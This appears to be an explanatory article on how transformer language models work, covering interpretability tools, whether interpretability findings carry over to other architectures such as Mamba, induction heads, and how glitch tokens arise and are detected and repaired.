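# AI safety findings that depend on transformer internals, and how long they are likely to hold

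## The parts of a language model that these findings refer to

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Safety researchers test these models' outputs and also examine their internals, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. The study of these internals is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have used it to investigate how chat models refuse requests, why certain odd strings disrupt their behavior, and whether their written reasoning accurately reflects what they compute.

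Almost all of this work has used transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether the field's concepts and tools are specific to transformers or reflect something more general about neural computation. Answering that for any one finding requires knowing which part of the model it is about.

### From a string of text to the next token

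A transformer receives text, such as the unfinished sum "2 + 2 =", as a sequence of ID numbers rather than characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into units called tokens and replaces each token with its ID number from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually comes from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

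OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows how several of the company's tokenizers split text. With r50k_base, the GPT-3 tokenizer, "2 + 2 = 4" becomes five tokens ("2", " +", " 2", " =", " 4"), each space attached to the symbol after it. With o200k_base, the GPT-4o tokenizer, the same string becomes seven, because the spaces before the second 2 and the 4 are separate tokens. After the equals sign, a model with the older tokenizer therefore has to predict " 4", while a model with the newer one has to predict a space and then the digit.

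Suppose the model uses the r50k_base tokenizer. The four tokens of "2 + 2 =" select four rows of the embedding table, a matrix with one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Each vector has d numbers, where d is the width of the model and ranges from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model then keeps one running vector per position, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

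Llama 2 7B, a much-studied open model, has 32 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in all. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the update that every one of these blocks performs. In simplified notation it is

h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream before the block, h_next is the residual stream after it, F is the block's own computation (attention or feed-forward), and norm is a rescaling. The Llama family uses RMSNorm, which multiplies the vector at each position by √d / ‖h‖, where d is the number of entries in the vector and ‖h‖ is its length. Leaving aside a learned scale that can be folded into the next weight matrix, norm(h) always has length √d, so the block receives only the direction of h.

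This arrangement is called pre-norm because the normalization comes before the block and off the main path. The original transformer normalized after the addition (post-norm), but almost all recent transformers are pre-norm, as Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) point out in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. This matters a good deal for interpretation because nothing rescales the stream itself in a pre-norm model, so its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every block so far. Post-norm rescales the running total at each step, which makes the contributions harder to separate.

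Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each block takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back through another. What one block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that touch it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for directions in the stream rather than single coordinates. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons contributing to it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already contributed to it.

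Attention is the one place in a standard transformer where positions exchange information. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the normalized vector at each position i by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all of a smaller size d_head (often 64 or 128 numbers). The weight that position i gives to position j is then

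A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_head) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_head)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all positions m from 1 to i, and j lies in the same range. The dot product q_i · k_j is a matching score, and dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The exponential makes every term positive. Dividing by the sum makes the weights at position i add up to one, which is what the name softmax refers to. Stopping the sum at i is the causal mask: no position has access to later tokens, and the first token has access only to itself.

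Suppose the scaled scores at the final token, " =", are 2, 0, 2 and 0 for the four tokens in order. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, so this head draws mainly on the two digits. If all four scores were equally low, the weights would still be 0.25 each, because softmax weights always add up to one. The head therefore cannot attend to nothing, which contributes to attention sinks.

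The head then forms the weighted average Σ_j A_ij v_j, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it adds. Llama also rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, because the dot product alone doesn't account for word order.

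The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It projects the normalized vector x into a space that is typically three or four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. Llama's version, SwiGLU, computes W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x). The W's are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Roughly, attention blocks move and combine information across positions, while feed-forward blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

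After the last block, the model normalizes the final vector at " =" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the chosen token is " 4", the software appends its ID, 604, to the input and starts another pass with five tokens.

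### Architecture, tokenizer and training recipe

The architecture is the fixed structure of the network: its layers, the way positions exchange information, the normalization and the residual connections. The tokenizer is separate from the network, and developers normally fix it before training starts. The training recipe is everything else that shapes the weights: the data, the objective, the optimizer and any later fine-tuning.

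Developers can vary these parts separately, and careful researchers do so in experiments. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8b, which is not a transformer, with BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size that had the same pre-training corpus. A difference between the two is some evidence about architecture, provided the tokenizers and the rest of the training setup are similar enough. But changing one part can require changing another. An embedding table has one row per token, for instance, so a new tokenizer requires a new table and, in practice, more training.

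Training comes in two stages. In pre-training the model processes a very large body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

−Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where x_i is the token that actually stands at position i and P is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives " 4" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Thanks to the causal mask, one pass over a text provides a prediction at every position at once. Pre-training accounts for most of a model's knowledge of language and of the world, and it leaves a base model whose only habit is to continue text.

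Post-training starts from those weights and uses much less text. It commonly includes fine-tuning on example conversations and then reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score highly with human raters, another model or an automatic check. An assistant's behavior comes largely from this stage, including answering in turns, following instructions, declining some requests and writing out long working before an answer. Paulo and colleagues did a small version of post-training when they fine-tuned their models on a public dataset of chats. Post-training usually doesn't change the layers or how they are connected.

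### Designs that differ from the standard transformer

An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space and recurrent models avoid this by storing information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, which they update at each token. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, singles out Mamba because its update rule depends on the current token, whereas earlier state-space models used the same rule for every token. RWKV is a recurrent model whose update rule derives from linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. Mamba and RWKV both keep a pre-norm residual stream between layers, which is why many transformer tools work on them.

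Hybrids combine the two approaches. Jamba, for example, mixes attention blocks with Mamba layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "hybrid" more broadly, for models that combine explicit, sparse, linear and state-space paths across layers, heads, branches or tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention blocks and replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs with learned weights. Barez and colleagues cite models ranging from 8 experts per layer to 256 or more.

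Diffusion language models start from a noisy or blanked-out response and improve many positions at once over a series of passes, instead of writing from left to right. The network that does this may be a transformer, in which case the main differences are the order of generation and, usually, the absence of a causal mask.

Byte-level models process text as raw bytes, which have only 256 possible values, instead of using a subword vocabulary. "2 + 2 =" is seven bytes. Ordinary prose is several times longer in bytes than in tokens, so a number of byte-level designs group bytes into larger patches inside the network.

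A looped model runs the same layers several times, which makes its computation deeper without adding weights. *LT2* (2026) presents looped transformers that replace the compute-intensive full attention inside the loop with linear, sparse or hybrid attention.

Some recent designs have several residual streams in parallel. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) traces the idea to the hyper-connections of Zhu and colleagues in 2024. With N streams the state at one position is a matrix X of N rows, and *xHC* (2026) gives the update as

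X_next = H_res X + H_post F(H_pre X)

where H_pre collapses the streams into one input for the block F, H_post distributes the block's output over the streams, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. In the "manifold-constrained" version of 2025 the entries of H_res are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one, so that repeated mixing over many layers cannot blow the signal up. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

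### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher runs the model on labelled texts, such as true and false statements, records the activation vector h at one layer, and fits weights W and an offset b so that W h + b predicts the label. High accuracy on new texts means that a linear readout can recover the property from the activations, but the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with the label.

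Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. Researchers usually average h over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and call the difference v. While the model runs, they replace h with h + αv and check whether the output changes. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. A change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has causal influence, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because adding one vector can disturb several features at once.

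Ablation removes a component or a direction from a model's computation. To ablate a component, such as an attention head, a researcher sets its output to zero or to its average. To ablate a direction, represented by a vector r of length one, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h · r) r, which removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting a component's output to zero is cruder than setting it to its average, because a later block may never have received a zero there during training and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

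Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. To find where a model holds the second number in "2 + 2 =", a researcher can run the model on both that prompt and "2 + 3 =", copy one component's activation at one position from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the logit of " 5" then rises relative to that of " 4", the component carries some of the relevant information. Repeating this across components and positions shows where the information affects the answer. The results are harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model, because a patch can change which experts later routers select, and the change in output then combines the effect of the patched information with the effect of the different routing.

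The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if the contributions of all later blocks were dropped from the sum above. Intermediate layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so a variant called the tuned lens first passes h through a linear map and offset learned for each layer. Small design choices also affect the readings. For example, the Mamba models that Paulo and colleagues examined use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and in their earliest layers the lens returns the input tokens instead of a prediction of the next one.

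A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It is a small separate network, fitted to a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns h into a list z that is several times longer than h, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

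in which the first term penalizes errors of reconstruction and ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries to zero. A larger λ buys sparser lists at the price of a worse reconstruction. The learned directions usually have to have length one, since otherwise the training could shrink every entry of z, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser. To find out what an entry stands for, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is active and proposes a description, which one can then test by steering along that direction.

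The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns is specific to the activations it was trained on. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted at one point in a training run works less well when researchers apply it at another point in the same run, even though the architecture, tokenizer and data source are unchanged.

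## What it means for a finding to depend on an architecture

When a sparse autoencoder loses accuracy partway through a model's training run, the directions it learned are out of date, but the procedure for learning them may work as well as before. Researchers who study model internals often make several claims at once, so whether a finding still holds depends on which claim is meant.

Induction heads are a convenient example because researchers have looked for them both in transformers and in models without attention. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in a text and the current token is "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Potter" to "Harry"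 and writes to the residual stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies it to the output. The circuit needs two layers because "Potter" and the second "Harry" have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

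### Values, mechanisms, representations and methods

A researcher who finds this circuit may report particular values, such as a vector or the layer and number of each head. They may also describe the mechanism, here a two-step algorithm that stores each token's predecessor and looks it up later. They may claim that the activations represent some property, such as the identity of the previous token, because a linear probe can recover it. Finally, they may contribute a method for finding any of these. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) use a common method, the prefix-matching score, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They give the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row and measure how much each head attends, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. Random tokens prevent the head from relying on familiar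 phrases.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Values are the most fragile. For example, head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change the model's computation. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore both produce the circuit but share none of its head numbers.

A method can miss a mechanism that is present. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on associative recall. The model receives key–value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then the query "C", and has to answer "3". The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the list, then restored the original activation between the first and second layers, one position at a time. In the widest transformer, restoring the position of the value "3" raised the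 probability of the right answer from about 5% back to 100%. This is expected under induction, because by then the value's position should hold information about its key. In the widest Mamba model, restoring that position had almost no effect, while restoring the query's position raised the probability from 5% back to 90%. Mamba therefore seemed to retrieve the answer directly, in one layer and without induction.

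Arora and colleagues then looked inside the layer. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, a learned weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. In nine of the ten checkpoints that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the token just after the value, and the recurrent part of the layer handled retrieval. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, and that their first test missed it because they had intervened after both steps were finished.

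A representation can also stay the same when the mechanism differs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models' activations are very similar before the layers where the models settle on an answer (0.875) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). It also reports that some of the shared features have no causal effect on the answer. In principle, the same mechanism could also use a different representation. An attention head reads the residual stream through a linear projection, which favors linear encodings. A design that computed its keys with a nonlinear network could carry out the same two steps of induction using an encoding that a linear probe would not detect.

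### Four outcomes after a change of design

When developers change the architecture, the tokenizer or the training recipe, an earlier finding holds unchanged if the original statement, including any numbers, is true of the new model. It holds after re-estimation if rerunning the same method on the new model yields new values for the same kind of finding. It fails if researchers can still run the test and the result is negative. It is no longer defined if the new model lacks the part it refers to. For instance, the prefix-matching score is no longer defined in Mamba because it is an average of attention weights, and Mamba has none.

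A finding that fails on a new architecture is easier to overlook than one that is undefined there because the component it describes is missing. An out-of-date probe still outputs a score for every input, but code that refers to a missing attention head stops with an error.

Whether a finding carries over to another architecture also depends on how detailed the original claim is. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. They patched activations along selected paths and traced Mamba's induction mainly to the recurrent state of layer 17, out of 24 layers. The short convolution in that layer combines A and B and writes the result into the state at the token after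 B, one position later than in a transformer. The claim that a particular pair of attention heads performs induction is undefined in Mamba, which has no attention heads. The claim that the model stores a token with its predecessor at the token's own position fails. The broader claim that the model stores the pair and later looks it up holds after re-estimation, with a convolution and a recurrent state in place of the two heads.

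A still broader description, such as that a model uses earlier text to predict later text, would be true of every language model but would not describe a mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared the two circuits by inspection, without measuring their similarity. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) argues that requiring components to match exactly is too strict, and presents a learned mapping that predicts one model's circuit from another's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm to estimate whether two models have the same interpretation without interpreting either of them. With both approaches, researchers still have to choose a level of detail.

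Design choices matter even within one architecture. When Arora and colleagues removed the short convolution from Mamba, it could no longer learn associative recall. It could still learn a related task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, using a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's. Smaller design changes can matter too. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares standard multi-head attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. Intervening on the most influential head changed the answer in 43% to 63% of cases in the standard models and in 20% of cases in the grouped-query models.

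### Trott's account of when two models correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what a researcher has studied when they study one model. He defines a model instance by its architecture (which includes its size), its initial parameters and its training data. Two Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds have the same architecture and training data but different initial parameters.

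Trott notes that one could add further items to the definition, such as the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on several variants of the same task and tested whether each circuit also explained the model's behavior on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. A mechanism found on one set of prompts may therefore be incomplete even for the model in which researchers found it, which is a good reason to add the prompts to the definition.

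Trott then proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two model instances can correspond. He takes the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers group cells by function, timing and connections even though individual nervous systems differ. Functional correspondence means that components in both models do the same job, even if they are in different places. Developmental correspondence means that they emerge at a similar point in training. Positional correspondence means that they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth. Relational correspondence concerns how components interact, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Configurational correspondence concerns geometry, for example whether the heads occupy the same region of weight space. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same,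 though agreement on other axes gives more confidence. By his reading of the literature, induction heads correspond on every axis except the configurational one, for which he cites no evidence.

His own experiment concerns a simpler component, the head that attends to the previous token, which he calls a 1-back head. He used nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and tested each model at 16 points in training on sentences from ten English stories. For each head h and a sentence of n tokens he computed

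R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i−1)

where A_h(i, i−1) is the attention that token i gives to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means that the head directs 80% of its attention, on average, one token back.

Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. Strong 1-back attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, across seeds and sizes. A single smooth curve based only on the logarithm of the training step fitted all the models' highest scores with R² = 0.95. Larger models had a somewhat earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. The heads' position was less consistent, and in the 14-million-parameter model they emerged in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Agreement between sizes was also low, although middle layers showed some tendency to score highest. In terms of the four outcomes, the approximate timing held unchanged from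 seed to seed, while the location held only after re-estimation.

The R² measures how well the curve fits the level of attention throughout training, not how precisely one can predict the onset. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the trajectories of models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, jump and then level off will correlate strongly. He deliberately chose small models from one family, trained on the same data, because generalization should succeed there if it succeeds anywhere. He measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to predictions.

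The figure of 2 billion tokens is probably specific to Pythia's training recipe. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with various batch sizes (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence), and also analyzed Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that induction heads start to form after about

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the batch size, C is the context size and T is a constant of about 574,000. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 410 million for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. The formula is for induction heads, but since these depend on previous-token heads, the timing of 1-back heads probably varies with the recipe as well. Neither batch size nor the optimizer appears in Trott's definition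 of a model instance. The two studies also disagree about size, which had no significant effect on timing in Aoyama and colleagues' regression.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon find the circuits in every new model, making it unnecessary to generalize from old ones. He replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how those circuits differ. Automation would make it routine to re-estimate findings on new models, but it would not help where a finding fails or where the tool relies on a component the new model lacks.

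### A finding with two causes

The definitions are harder to apply when architecture and data produce a result together. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, without a change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads play a major role in it, though researchers still dispute how large.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight image–label pairs and then one more image to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In some sequences, called "bursty", the final character also appeared three times among the eight pairs, so the network could instead copy its label from there. To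 test the networks, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to characters the networks had never seen, so a network could learn the right label only from the examples in the sequence.

Transformers learned to do in-context learning only when the training data were both bursty and contained many rare characters. LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, two older designs, never learned it, even with the same number of parameters and the data that had worked for transformers.

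The finding depends on the architecture and the data together. It fails if an LSTM replaces the transformer while the data stay bursty, and also if the data lose their burstiness while the transformer stays. Anyone who varied only one of the two would have attributed this ability entirely to that one. The architecture has no separate share of the ability, just as a rectangle's width has no separate share of its area, so we can only say what was changed and what was held fixed.

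Later work narrows the claim about architecture. *Mamba* (2023) reports 99.8% accuracy on selective copying, a task that requires the model to reproduce certain tokens and ignore others. Accuracy was 56.4% when the same surrounding design used S4, an earlier recurrent layer that lacks Mamba's token-dependent update rule. Wang and colleagues point out that Mamba can also learn in context, so the negative result of Chan and colleagues applies to the recurrent networks they tested, not to recurrent models in general.

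Whatever the training data, a recurrent model differs from a transformer in having a state of fixed size. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b histories, so a long enough list of arbitrary pairs will exceed its capacity. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the memory any recurrent model needs for exact associative recall grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba also needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges. The two architectures can therefore have the same mechanism but differ in how much it can handle.

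In language models, changing the training data can be enough to make a finding fail, even when the architecture stays the same. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 copies of a two-layer transformer on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were such recurrences, induction heads formed as long as the same successor followed at least 30% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed at that frequency of recurrence or any higher one.

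A negative result of this kind also depends on when the researchers stopped training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that, without burstiness, rare tokens and variation within classes, in-context learning emerges much later or not at all. Researchers who stop training early cannot know which of the two would have happened. The ability can also fade with further training, as it did in some of Chan and colleagues' models, which came to rely more on memorized labels.

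The tokenizer may matter here too. Aoyama and colleagues observe that splitting words into subword tokens increases the number of repeated token pairs in ordinary text, because the pieces of a word recur together whenever the word does. With whole-word tokens, the same documents would contain fewer repeated pairs, and a model's induction heads might form differently.

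## Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model can't handle normally, even when the task is only to repeat it. For example, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, about the game studio Nitrome. The tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. When they deleted a space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model talked about curry dishes.

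### The discovery in 2023

Jessica Cooper (then Rumbelow) and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens in 2023 in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. While grouping token embeddings by similarity, they noticed odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" near the center of the whole set. GPT-3 models could not repeat these strings. One answered "distribute" when they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and some replies were evasive or insulting.

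Many of the glitch tokens made GPT-3's output vary at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. A likely reason is that several candidates had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding differences between runs changed which one had the highest logit.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" turned out to be the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upward. Another LessWrong post, *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, looked for the origins of the GPT-2 glitch tokens that were still unexplained. Its author tokenized OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, found the tokens that rarely occurred, and read the passages around them. This explained every token on the list except two strings of question marks.

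### How a token ends up almost untrained

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) attributes glitch tokens to training the tokenizer separately from the model. Developers often train the model on different text from the tokenizer, or on a filtered version of the same text. A username that occurs thousands of times in the tokenizer's text can get its own token. If developers then remove the pages containing it from the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model almost never receives it.

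Byte-pair encoding can produce glitch tokens even when the tokenizer's training data matches the model's, because the pieces it merges into longer tokens stay in the vocabulary. For example, one tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the smaller token "rastructure", which hardly ever occurs on its own. The LessWrong post *A new class of glitch tokens* calls these tokens BPE subtoken artifacts.

The training procedure explains what happens to the token's vector. A row of the embedding table receives a gradient only when its token is in the input. If the token never occurs, the only force on the row is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step:

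e_next = (1 − ηλ) e

Here e is the row, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. If weight decay is not applied to embeddings, the row keeps its random starting value. Its direction is arbitrary in both cases. Normalization before the first block partly undoes the shrinkage, so the block may still receive a substantial but meaningless vector.

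The unembedding matrix does change, because the model assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry at every position. The gradient of the loss for token v's row u_v is

(p_v − y_v) h

where p_v is the probability the model gave to v, y_v is 1 if v was the actual next token and 0 otherwise, and h is the final normalized vector. For a token that never occurs, y_v is always 0, so each step pushes its row slightly away from h. All unused tokens receive nearly the same pushes, and their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

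### Three ways to find them

Land and Bartolo use these traces in the weights to avoid prompting a model with its entire vocabulary. They first decode and re-encode every token, and set aside special markers, fragments of multi-byte characters and tokens that the tokenizer can never output. Next they rank the rest by an indicator. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the indicator can be the length of the embedding row. If it uses one matrix for both, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and compute each token's cosine distance from that average, r:

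1 − (u_v · r) / (‖u_v‖ ‖r‖)

"Fishing for Magikarp" (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looks for glitch tokens by measuring how far each token's vector is from the vectors of tokens known to be unused. A small distance suggests that the model rarely or never encountered the token in training. The paper then tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens by asking the model to repeat them, and confirms a token if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. This test is needed because an unusual vector doesn't always cause a failure.

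GlitchHunter, a tool by Li and colleagues, relies on the fact that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space. It links each token to its nearest neighbors, divides the resulting graph into clusters and tests some tokens from each. It then repeats the process on the clusters with many failures. This method needed 73.4% fewer queries than testing every token. Its precision reached 99.44%, but its average recall was 63.2%, so on average it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

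Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search by the uncertainty of the output instead. They prompt the model to repeat a token t and compute the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σ_v p(v | t) log p(v | t)

which is near zero if the model is sure of its answer and large if it spreads probability over many tokens. Testing every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner estimates the entropy of a nearby token t′ from the gradient:

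H(t′) ≈ H(t) + ∇H(t) · (e_t′ − e_t)

The method tests the neighboring tokens with the highest estimated entropy, moves to the one the model is most uncertain about, and continues from there. It does not depend on how a particular training recipe treats unused embeddings, and it outperformed earlier detectors on ten models from five families. But it can miss confident mistakes, because a model that always replaces a token with the same wrong word has low entropy.

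### How common they are

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as glitch tokens, including 67 tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J. Because they prompted only the top 2% of candidates, their method could not have confirmed a much larger share.

Behavioral tests give far larger counts. Li and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or state its length. They found 7,895 in seven models, which use three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used only a repetition prompt, but reported 6,425 failures among the 32,000 tokens of the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

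The most recent counts are by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, who tested every token in ten models. The results for seven of them were:

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed repetition | Failed repetition, spelling or length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
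| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.0%) | 31,040 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |

The table shows that thousands of entries in each current vocabulary still fail elementary tests. The figures are not evidence of a tenfold increase since 2024, because the test is much broader and partly measures how well a model spells and counts. The two Llama models have the same tokenizer and were built from largely the same data, yet the smaller one failed on 6,148 more tokens. Even the repetition test requires an exact byte match, which is stricter than Land and Bartolo's criterion.

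There are only scattered reports of glitch tokens in proprietary models. Tang and colleagues cite forum posts about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, and a user's bug report of an endless repetition loop in GPT-6. Such loops can have causes other than glitch tokens.

### Repair by changing the tokens

Early repairs changed the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues moved the activations for glitch tokens closer to the normal range and repaired 50.06% of the tokens on average. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) added small trained branches that activate only on certain inputs, and reported a repair rate of 86.88%.

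Tang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter the token IDs it receives. The most obvious method is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer outputs smaller pieces. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 40.73% of glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure".

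GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer and replaces glitch tokens afterwards. For each one it lists the sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests up to eight in full prompts. A candidate has to pass three basic tests. GlitchPatch then scores it on m = 12 further prompts:

U = N_fix/m − 2 N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 Δ/8

N_fix is the number of failed prompts that succeed with the replacement, N_reg is the number of successful prompts that fail with it, m₊ is the number that succeeded with the original token, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token succeeded on six prompts. A replacement that fixes five others, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.41. If it also breaks one, the score drops to 0.08, and if it breaks two, the score drops to −0.25. GlitchPatch selects the highest-scoring replacement above 0.05 and stores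 it if it passes four more prompts. When the model is in use, the software looks up each incoming token and substitutes the stored sequence if there is one.

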